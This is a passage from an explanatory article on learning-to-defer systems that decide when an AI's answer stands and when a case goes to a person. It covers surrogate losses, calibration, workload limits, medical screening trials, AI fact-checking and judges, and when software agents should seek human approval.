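The advantage can also be small when the classifier is flexible enough for the task. On tweets that a simulated moderator might label as hate speech, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy and separate estimates reached 92.4%. A rejector given the moderator's true error rates reached 93.2%, so neither method had much room to improve.

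Many organisations can't use joint training because they buy a finished AI system or can't afford to retrain it. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, where the classifier is fixed and only the deferral rule can change. Comparing expected losses is still the best rule, but the organisation has to estimate how often the system's answers are right on inputs like $x$, which may differ from the probability the system assigns to those answers.

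One way to do this is to train a model to predict the difference directly, using past cases scored 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the system was right, and 0 otherwise. Soen and colleagues instead create two versions of the data, one weighted towards cases where the system does well and the other towards cases where the person does well, and defer to the person on inputs that are relatively more common in the second. One form of their method gives the same decisions as the rule above. In their experiments, it was competitive with common alternatives and more robust when they corrupted the data in various ways.

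### Training the two together

Minimising the joint loss directly is impractical. The loss changes in whole-number steps as answers flip from right to wrong, so a small change to the model usually leaves it the same and doesn't show how to improve the model. Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if the model that minimises it also minimises the original loss.

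Mozannar and Sontag get a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more label. A classifier with three labels now has four scores, and the softmax function turns these into positive outputs $q$ that add up to 1. The loss on one case is

$$-\log q_y-\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards a high output for the correct label. The second rewards a high output for "defer", but only on cases the person got right. When the model is used, it predicts the label with the highest output, or defers to the person if the output for "defer" is higher still.

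To see why this works, average the loss over everything that could happen on a given input. The result is

$$-\sum_k \eta_k\log q_k-a\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The weights $\eta_k$ add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to $1+a$. A sum of this form is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights, which gives

$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+a},\qquad q_{\text{defer}}=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

Suppose the three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the person is right with probability 0.8. Every figure is divided by 1.8:

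| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ideal output | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.444 |

The output for "defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the person. If the person were right only half the time, the outputs would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.067 and 0.333, and the classifier would answer. Dividing all the values by the same number doesn't change their order, so choosing the largest ideal output always matches the best rule when asking the person carries no penalty.

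The choice of surrogate matters in practice. Mozannar and Sontag tried an earlier loss from Madras and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They simulated a person who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The model learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training pictures fell towards zero while the person's stayed constant, which made deferring look worse and worse.

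Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training pictures and a person who knew five of the ten classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate estimates. The separate estimates required training two networks on the same few pictures.

Consistency, though, is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. A real model can underfit, meaning it fails to learn patterns in the data. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) mentions a later correction to the softmax loss for this problem. Mozannar and Sontag also let engineers reduce the weight of the first term on cases the person gets right, which is the "credit" in their simulation. This can help a small classifier specialise, but it sacrifices consistency and makes the classifier weaker on the cases it hands over.

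### Recovering the person's accuracy

The 0.444 in the example isn't the person's chance of being right. To recover that, divide the output for "defer" by the total of the other outputs:

$$a=\frac{q_{\text{defer}}}{1-q_{\text{defer}}}=\frac{0.444}{0.556}=0.8$$

Dividing the output for label 1 by the same 0.556 recovers its probability of 0.6. An office needs these figures to account for the burden of asking a person. If asking counts as 0.15 of an error, the person's net figure is 0.65, which is above 0.6, so the system should still defer. If it counts as 0.25, the net figure falls to 0.55 and the classifier should answer.

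The recovered accuracy can exceed 100%. For a person who is always right, the model should output exactly 0.5 for "defer", but the softmax function allows higher outputs. An output of 0.55 would convert to an accuracy of 122%. Smaller errors also grow in the conversion. If the output in the example were 0.494 instead of 0.444, the person's estimated accuracy would rise from 80% to about 98%.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the softmax version of learning to defer often gives impossible estimates of a person's accuracy. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated person who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the others. The model's estimate of that person's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images.

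When the estimated probability that the person is right is above 1, which is impossible, the system may still send the case to the right place, because the largest output may still be the right one. But the estimate can't be used to subtract costs, rank cases or tell a doctor how risky a decision is. Rounding it down to 1 doesn't fix this, because the system then reports that the person is certain to be right. After rounding, the estimates differed from how often the person was actually right by 7.6 percentage points on average.

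Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to give every label, and "defer", its own yes-or-no question instead of making them share a total of 1. The model's score $g$ for "defer" then becomes an estimate of the person's accuracy through the formula

$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent, and it reduced the average calibration error to 3.0 points. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that the method might falter when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

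Cao and colleagues traced the fault to something more general than softmax. They proved that an unbounded estimate arises whenever this kind of surrogate treats "defer" as interchangeable with the other labels. The class probabilities have to share a total of 1, but the person's accuracy is a separate number and shouldn't compete with them. Their asymmetric version applies softmax to the labels alone and computes the person's accuracy as

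$$a=\frac{e^{g_{\text{defer}}}}{e^{g_{\text{defer}}}+\sum_k e^{g_k}-\max_k e^{g_k}}$$

In the worked case, the exponentials could be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the labels and 1.6 for "defer". The formula then gives the correct value, 1.6 / (1.6 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

An estimate of the person's accuracy can fall between 0 and 1 and still be wrong, so an office should check it whichever loss it uses. The office can set aside cases where the person's answer is known, group them by estimated accuracy, and count how often the person was right in each group.

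### When staff time is limited

If the staff can't take every case that the rule would send them, the office should rank the cases by expected benefit, $a(x)-\max_k\eta_k(x)$, and defer from the top. With different costs per case, it would subtract those too. Suppose five cases arrive and the person has time for two:

| Case | Classifier's highest probability | Person's chance of being right | Expected benefit |
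|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The person should take cases 1 and 3, which prevents 0.32 errors on average. Sending the person cases 2 and 4, the two where the classifier is least confident, would add 0.10 errors.

When cases arrive one at a time, the office needs a threshold instead of a ranking. Ruggieri and Pugnana report that the optimal rule is a threshold on the expected benefit, and they describe how to set it using cases held back from training. An office that can review 10% of its cases calculates the benefit for each held-back case and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile. If it later hires more reviewers, it can lower the threshold without retraining the system. In *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, Ponomarev (2026) builds a method around this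 kind of ranking and reports better results than existing methods on pictures labelled by volunteers.

The percentile fixes the average workload, but not the workload on a given day. With 1,000 independent cases a day and a 10% deferral rate, the staff will get 120 or more deferred cases on roughly one day in fifty. Real cases cluster, so the peaks will usually be worse. The office has to either keep some spare capacity or let the classifier answer the cases where deferral helps least on busy days.

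How well the classifier copes with those extra cases depends heavily on how it was trained. Cao and colleagues tested this with pictures in 100 classes and a simulated person who was right 94% of the time on 60 of them and guessed on the rest:

| Training loss | Deferred with no limit | Error rate with no limit | Error rate when deferring at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 60% | 18.7% | 59.4% |
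| One-vs-all | 30% | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 15% | 19.3% | 22.9% |

With unlimited staff, the three systems are about equally accurate, and a buyer who compared only those figures might pick the first. But when staff can take only a tenth of the pictures, the first system gets most pictures wrong. It had deferred more than half the pictures to the person, and its classifier was poor at many of those. An office should therefore test a jointly trained system at the deferral rate its staff can handle, and also with no deferral, since staff may be away or the network may fail.

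### Several experts

When several people could take a case, the system compares the classifier's highest probability with each person's chance of being right minus the cost of asking them. If the classifier's highest probability is 0.60, a consultant has a 0.80 chance of being right at a cost of 0.15, and a nurse has a 0.72 chance at a cost of 0.02, then the consultant's net figure is 0.65 and the nurse's is 0.70, so the case should go to the nurse. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses a cost of this kind, with a weight on each expert's errors and a fixed fee for consulting them.

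The softmax loss extends to this setting with one "defer" output per person, but its fault carries over. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick, 2023) showed that a calibration error for one expert spreads to the estimates for the others. Suppose two experts are right with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The ideal outputs for deferring to them are 0.32 and 0.28, which leaves 0.40 for the labels. Dividing the first expert's output by the labels' share gives that expert's accuracy, 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8. If training raises the second expert's output to 0.38 and the labels' share falls to 0.30, the first expert's estimated accuracy becomes 0.32 / 0.30, or 107%. The one-vs-all version avoids this in theory, though Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between it and the softmax version in practice.

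Workload limits also complicate the choice, because sending each case to the best available person can use up the time of someone who is needed more on another case. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one case. Ana's probability of being right is 0.95 on the first case and 0.90 on the second, and Ben's is 0.90 on the first and 0.50 on the second. If the system gives Ana the first case because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and they can expect 1.45 correct answers in total. If they swap, they can expect 1.80. The system should therefore assign cases in batches where it can.

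*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) designs a system that accounts for limits on experts' workload and lets how much a mistake counts vary from case to case. Experts may also be unavailable, so *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a system for glaucoma screening, estimates separately whether a person should see the case and which of the available specialists it should be.

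For deferred cases where one person's opinion isn't enough, Verma and colleagues also propose using a technique called conformal prediction to choose a group of experts to ask.

### Doubt about the rejector

A rejector, like any model, can be badly fitted. It also has to return 0 or 1 even on an unusual case, where it may have no good basis for choosing. Conformal prediction lets a model return more than one answer when its prediction is uncertain.

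For a classifier, the method might start with 1,000 cases that have known answers and that the model hasn't trained on. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. To include the correct label about 90% of the time, the system uses as its cutoff the score that roughly 90% of these cases don't exceed. If the cutoff is 0.75, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.25 for each new case. In the worked case, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would list the first two labels.

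The 90% is an average over all cases, so the list could include the right answer 95% of the time for common diseases but only 50% of the time for a rare one. The 90% also holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to the rejector, which can then return "defer", "don't defer" or both. They report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. An earlier workshop version tested two uses, abstention and consensus. When the rejector returns both options, an office could abstain by holding the case back, or seek consensus by getting an answer from both the person and the system and accepting it if they agree. Both uses take extra staff time, so the office has to include these cases in its workload.

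### Deferral without a trained rejector

In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) describe a system that defers without a learned rejector. It makes a conformal list of labels for each case. If the list has one label, the system issues it. If the list has several, the system checks how accurately each expert has told those labels apart in the past and sends the case to the best one. An expert with a mediocre overall record may therefore be the right choice for separating two similar diseases. Experts can join or leave without any retraining, as long as the system has a record of their past answers.

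The method was tested on CIFAR-10 pictures that 2,571 volunteers had labelled. The best version labelled 99.57% of pictures correctly, compared with 92.39% for its classifier alone. Choosing the volunteer with the best record for every picture, in hindsight, gave 98.95%.

The method reduced the average number of pictures per consulted person by a factor of eleven compared with always using the best volunteer, mostly by spreading the work over more people. The volunteers still labelled about 5,600 of the 9,000 pictures, so total human work fell by only 37%. In a second test, the system consulted people on about 11 of 200 pictures and raised accuracy from 97.5% to 98.6%, even though the people had labelled distorted versions of the pictures and the classifier was given undistorted ones.

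These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever conformal error rate turned out to give the highest accuracy, while an office has to fix that rate in advance. The main CIFAR-10 test also used nearly all the available answers from each volunteer, about 20 per class. With about 15 per class, the method was about as accurate as choosing the volunteer in hindsight, and with fewer it was less accurate.

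A more basic limitation is that the system uses the human records only to choose who gets a deferred case. It decides whether to defer based on the classifier's uncertainty, as in Chow's rule, so it will hand over a case even when every available expert is worse at it than the classifier. Bary and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats an expert as equally good on all cases with the same label. If a moderator judges hate speech well in one dialect and badly in another, the method would miss the difference, which a learned rejector can learn from the text.

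### The data to collect

All of these methods need cases with known correct answers, so the problem of outcomes nobody sees applies to them too. They differ in what else they need and in how they tend to fail:

| Method | Human answers needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate estimates | A sample large enough to model when the person errs | The classifier wastes effort on cases the person will take |
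| Joint training with softmax | One for every training case, unless a model fills them in | Impossible accuracy estimates, excessive deferral and a weak classifier when staff are short |
| Joint training with one-vs-all or asymmetric softmax | The same | Smaller calibration errors, but the classifier may still be weak on deferred cases |
| Rejector for a fixed system | A sample on which the system's answers are also known | Misjudges the system if the sample overlaps with its training data |
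| Several experts with workload limits | At least one per case, with the name of the person who gave it | Poor estimates for people with few recorded answers |
| Conformal lists with expert records | Roughly 15 to 20 per class from each expert in the CIFAR-10 test | Defers cases on which the experts are worse than the system |

Getting a human answer for every training case may cost more than the policy will save. But the joint loss uses only whether the person was right, and a model can learn to predict that from a smaller sample. Mozannar and Sontag trained such a model on 5,000 pictures labeled by a simulated person, used it to predict whether that person would be right on 50,000 others, and then trained the classifier and rejector on all of them. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test pictures. Separate estimates reached 95.1%, slightly below the 95.2% that the simulated person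 achieved alone.

The joint system was more accurate but required much more human work. It deferred 48% of pictures, compared with 21% for the separate estimates, so each additional error avoided took about 23 extra reviews. If avoiding one error isn't worth that many reviews, the less accurate system is the better choice. An office can't tell this from accuracy alone, so it should also ask for the deferral rate.

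Bary and colleagues describe other ways to manage with fewer human answers. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro treat missing human answers as unknowns to estimate during training, and their method can control how much work each person gets. Tailor and colleagues train a policy on a group of experts so that it can adapt to a new expert from a few of that person's answers. This could suit a hospital where staff rotate, though it requires data from many people at the start.

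Whatever the method, the sample should include cases that the office expects the system to decide itself. If people answer only the cases that an existing rejector sends them, there will be no data on how they do on the rest with which to train a new one. The same gap arises in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), which tracks people whose accuracy changes during the day. The system there can check whether a person was right only on cases it deferred.

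The sample also has to be large enough to check the combined system separately for each group of people it affects. In the hate speech experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds. When separate estimates determined whether the classifier or the moderator judged each tweet, the gap grew to 45 points. The company could not have predicted a gap that large from the classifier's record or the moderator's.

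## Tests in medical screening, rating of AI answers and agents' actions

The moderator in the hate speech experiment was simulated, as are most experts in research on deferral. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* attributes this to the scarcity of large public datasets with answers from several real experts. Researchers usually take a dataset with known answers and make the simulated expert wrong at a chosen rate, often on whole classes of images, as in the CIFAR-10 tests.

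Such an expert makes the rejector's task too easy, because a rejector that can tell frogs from horses can also predict when the expert will be right. A real person's mistakes depend more on how hard each case is. If the AI system makes errors on the same cases, deferring them helps less.

*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud detection dataset for testing deferral, describes another approach, training a model to imitate the expert. If this model uses the same algorithm as the AI system, the two may agree more often than a person and the system would. Simulations can therefore make deferral look better or worse than it is.

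Some researchers use recorded answers from real people instead. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses pictures that 30 people each labelled and picks one of the 30 answers at random as the expert's. The mistakes are real, but the "expert" changes from picture to picture, so the rejector can't learn any individual's strengths. The people also weren't labelling a queue of pictures that a system had found difficult.

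Real experts also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% early in the day to 71.70% by late morning. A policy based on their early results would send them too many cases late in the morning. Mou and colleagues tested their remedy on simulated experts, some with accuracy curves based on those of real picture labellers.

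A few experiments have tested deferral systems with people. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues that covers 63 papers on deferral, mentions one experiment in which people using such a system did better than either people or the AI alone. They were also more satisfied than people working without it. Larger tests come from medical screening and from checking language models' answers.

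### CoDoC and recorded diagnoses

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google and DeepMind described CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use a diagnostic AI system's answer or send the case to clinicians. They tested it on past screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

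CoDoC uses only the diagnostic system's confidence score, not the X-ray, so a hospital can add CoDoC to a product it isn't allowed to modify. To train CoDoC, the hospital needs to know, for each past case, the score, the clinicians' opinion and whether the patient had the disease.

Suppose the AI system flags a group of women who all have the score $z$. Sending them to a reader improves specificity if the reader clears some healthy women, but it lowers sensitivity, the share of cancers found, if the reader misses some cancers. CoDoC weighs one against the other, and its rule for these women is equivalent to deferring when

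$$(1-\lambda)\,g(z)>\lambda\,m(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ is the share, among all healthy women, who have this score and whom the reader would clear. Similarly, $m(z)$ is the share, among all women with cancer, who have this score and whose cancer the reader would miss. The weight the hospital puts on sensitivity is $\lambda$. For women whom the AI system would clear, CoDoC instead compares the cancers a reader would catch with the false alarms the reader would raise.

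If deferring a narrow band of scores would clear 5% of all healthy women and miss 1% of all cancers, CoDoC defers when $\lambda$ is 0.5, because $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ is more than $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. When $\lambda$ is 0.9, it keeps the AI system's answer, because $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ is less than $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

A hospital may have only a few dozen cancers from which to estimate these shares, and many different cut-offs will then fit its past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data across neighbouring scores. On large datasets, smoothing gave nearly the same results as searching for the best cut-offs directly, but on a small one it did better on new cases.

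The table gives sensitivity followed by specificity:

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI system alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, set to find more cancers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| UK mammograms, set to reduce false alarms | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
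| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The UK test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The second row is the more convincing UK result because CoDoC did slightly better than this procedure on both measures while cutting readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

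In the first row, CoDoC found about 0.5 more cancers per thousand women screened but raised about ten more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as non-inferior because it was one percentage point lower, within the five-point margin they allowed. A screening programme might accept this trade-off, but it should weigh the added false alarms against the extra cancers found.

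The US result looks even better, with far fewer false alarms and about half as many readings, but the test included only about 30 cancers. A sensitivity of 96.7% therefore means CoDoC found 29 of them, and one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by over three percentage points.

The tuberculosis test used five commercial AI systems and X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka. CoDoC improved three of the systems but required one human reading for every three or four patients. It didn't improve the two strongest, from manufacturers 4 and 5. In the last row of the table, specificity rises but sensitivity falls.

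To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer cases in up to ten separate ranges of confidence scores. Even with these advantages, it could barely improve on those two AI systems, so no rule based on the confidence score alone would have been worth using. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system. If the check shows little improvement, a rejector that examines the X-ray itself might still find cases to defer.

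All of these results are simulations based on past records. When CoDoC deferred a case, the researchers looked up what clinicians had said about it years earlier, when they were reading every case without an AI system. These results don't show whether the same clinicians would do as well if most of the images they read in a day were doubtful. They might look harder because they know the cases are difficult, or they might tire sooner.

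### MASAI and randomised evidence

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related arrangement with working radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. The software also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University.

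*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
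| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that the new arrangement isn't much worse at preventing interval cancers, but not proof that it is better.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the 80 or so extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The published rates imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI support, compared with 260 and 93 without it. If only the number of interval cancers had changed, sensitivity would have risen to about 76%.

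Finding those cancers early may have spared some women a later and more dangerous diagnosis, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many women were in each group.

Earlier analyses of the trial found 44% less reading work for staff and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The 44% saving is close to the maximum for this design, since reducing every case from two readers to one would save 50%.

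MASAI is much stronger evidence than the CoDoC simulations because its results include the effects of how radiologists responded to the software. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with results at that time. But MASAI did not test whether AI should decide some cases alone, since a radiologist still read every image. CoDoC's larger simulated savings depended on letting the AI system clear or recall some women without a radiologist.

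The trial also tested the risk score and the marks on the image together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The marks might have helped radiologists find more cancers while the score saved the time. A hospital that bought only the score can't assume it would get the same increase in detection.

### Fact-checking by confidence

Companies that develop language models increasingly use other models to check their models' answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether people could improve on such a checker. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models and asked both people and an AI system whether each was accurate. They treated labels from high-quality human raters as the correct answers.

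The AI system searched the web, collected quotations and judged the sentence. It did this 50 times for each sentence and gave the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with this verdict, and was fairly well calibrated.

The 475 people in the first experiment came from an online recruitment service and had no special training in fact-checking. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, with an average of 5.5 people rating each sentence, were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI system.

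The researchers then kept the AI system's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's verdict otherwise. People decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI system, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

A confidence threshold worked here because, as the AI system's confidence dropped, people's accuracy fell more slowly than the system's. If the raters had been less accurate than the system on the low-confidence sentences, the threshold would have lowered accuracy, as Chow's rule did with the second person in the opening worked example.

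People's votes prevented about 30 errors but took roughly 1,540 ratings, or about 50 per error. That effort could be worthwhile if the labels are for a test set that a company will use for years, but it may not be if they are for routine monitoring.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the reported gain is somewhat optimistic. This is less of a concern because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI system alone.

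Jain and colleagues next gave people help with the sentences that the AI system was unsure about. Of the nine versions they tried, the only one that clearly improved accuracy showed the system's search results and quotations but left out its reasoning and verdict.

When the AI system's verdict was right, this version raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Also showing the system's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to around 85% when the system was right but significantly lowered it when the system was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Deferral makes this problem worse because it selects the cases where the system's verdict is least reliable.

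With quotations and a majority vote, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the system's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning made people less accurate.

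### Language-model judges that abstain

Another common task is deciding which of two answers people would prefer. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) designed a method that lets a language model judge only the pairs on which it is likely to agree with most people. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement, and the method looks for a confidence threshold that meets it.

The search uses about 500 pairs that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold, under which the model judges few pairs, and relaxes it step by step until the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be above the user's limit. It then uses the previous threshold.

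For example, with a limit of 10%, a strict threshold might let the model judge 100 of the pairs and disagree with people on 5. If the true rate were 10%, 5 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 6% of the time. That is below the 10% risk the method accepts here, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold might let the model judge 200 pairs and disagree on 15. The observed rate of 7.5% is still below the limit, but a model with a true rate of 10% would have 15 or fewer disagreements about 14% of the time, so the looser threshold fails.

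This margin for chance made the system much more likely to meet its target. Jung and colleagues randomly split a set of summaries into calibration and test pairs 1,000 times. When they chose the threshold that reached 90% agreement on the calibration pairs, without the margin, GPT-4 judged 57.7% of the test pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of the runs. With the margin, their system judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of the runs.

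The system used three models. The cheapest judged a pair if it was confident enough and otherwise passed it to a stronger one. All three are now obsolete, but the procedure for setting thresholds doesn't depend on which models an office uses.

Models often overstate their confidence when judging preferences. To correct this, the researchers showed the model examples of different people's past choices, asked for a judgement based on each person's examples, and averaged the results. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error. Better confidence scores don't change the guarantee, but they let the model judge more pairs before it has to stop.

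On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the three-model system met the target in 91% of runs and judged 63.2% of the pairs. These figures can't be used to compare accuracy directly, because the system left out the pairs it found hardest, and GPT-4 would probably also have scored higher on the easier pairs.

The remaining 36.8% got no rating. The experiment therefore shows how to make an AI judge more reliable by letting it abstain, but not how well people and AI do together. It also can't show a gain over people, because people's choices were the standard of correctness.

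Sending each unrated pair to one person might not help much. In a separate check, people agreed with the majority on 90.2% of the pairs that the system judged, but on only 81.5% of those it left unrated. Some of these unrated pairs may have no clear answer, and an office would need either several opinions on each or permission to record a tie.

### Agents' actions

Every test above concerns a label, which an office can hold back while somebody checks it. A software agent is an AI system that takes actions such as editing files, sending emails or making purchases, often in a long series of steps. Its default output is the action it would take if nobody stopped it. People can override it by refusing an action when it asks for approval or by interrupting it while it works.

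The expected-loss test still applies, but the size of a possible loss varies far more between actions than between labels. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $H$ the harm it would then do, $d$ the chance that a reviewer would notice, and $c$ the cost of asking. If reviewers rarely block good actions, asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,H>c$$

For a reversible action, $H$ is mostly the cost of undoing it, plus any harm done in the meantime. For an irreversible one, it is the full damage. Suppose that asking costs 1 euro of someone's time and that the reviewer notices 80% of wrong actions:

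| Action | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Expected harm prevented by asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the company's documents | 20% | €0.50 | €0.08 | No |
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | 10% | €2 | €0.16 | No |
| Send an email to a customer | 2% | €200 | €3.20 | Yes |
| Delete records that have no backup | 0.1% | €500,000 | €400 | Yes |

A rule based on confidence alone would mistakenly require human approval for the searches and file edits, where the agent is most likely to be wrong, but not for deleting the records. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* has the same limitation if an office applies it to actions, because it counts every disagreement equally. An agent could stay within a limit of 5% wrong actions even if every wrong action were a deletion.

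Making an action reversible is often better than asking for approval. If the company backs up its records and can restore them for 300 euros, the expected harm prevented by asking falls from 400 euros to 24 cents. The agent can then go ahead without approval, provided that somebody would notice a wrong deletion while the backup still exists.

Unnecessary requests take up the reviewer's time and can also make serious requests less effective. If the agent asks about every search and edit, the reviewer may start approving requests without reading them. If the reviewer's chance of noticing a wrong action then falls from 80% to 20%, asking about the deletion would prevent 100 euros of expected harm instead of 400.

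An office can't tell from its approval rate whether this has happened, just as the hospital couldn't tell from its radiologists' falling rejection rate. The office can find out by inserting some wrong actions into a test copy of its systems and counting how many the reviewers refuse. It can also time the reviews, since nobody can read a forty-line command in one second.

The fact-checking results suggest showing reviewers the evidence, such as the exact files or recipients affected, rather than the agent's own opinion that the action is safe. Those results come from people checking sentences, so an office should test this on its own reviewers.

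Interrupting an agent takes less of people's time than approving every step, but the interruption usually comes after a mistake. If an agent acts every five seconds and a person checks on it every ten minutes, a mistake goes unnoticed for five minutes on average, and the agent takes another 60 actions in that time. That may be acceptable if someone can undo all 60. Interrupting after an irreversible action is too late, so the agent should stop and ask before taking one.

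Long tasks make some supervision necessary even when each step is reliable. An agent that is right on 99% of steps, with independent errors, has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 steps. Some harm also comes from combinations of steps. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email may each be routine, but emailing the list to a stranger is not. A rule based only on the current action would miss this, so it should also depend on what the agent has already done.

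Some agents decide for themselves when to ask a human. To judge how well they decide, an office has to inspect actions they didn't ask about as well, because the mistakes they missed are among those. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and asks about 500, of which 50 are wrong. The office checks a random 200 of the other 9,500 and finds 2 wrong. That suggests about 95 of the 9,500 are wrong, which would mean the agent asked about only around a third of its mistakes.

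With only 2 errors in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 340. The office can get a more useful estimate by checking a larger share of the actions that could do serious harm, and it should check every irreversible one if there are few enough.

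## Choosing between written rules, learned policies and discretion

The opening worked example can show how the three arrangements compare on the same set of cases, this time 10,000, of which 2,000 are type A. The figures are illustrative. The AI system alone makes 1,000 errors and the person alone makes 1,500. If a written rule requires the person to override the system on every type A case, the person makes 200 errors on those cases and the system makes 400 on the rest, for a total of 600.

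Now suppose that type A is a mixture of two groups that nobody has noticed:

| Group | Cases | System right | Person right | System's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1,200 | 55% | 90% | 540 | 120 |
| A2 | 800 | 92.5% | 90% | 60 | 80 |
| All others | 8,000 | 95% | 83.75% | 400 | 1,300 |

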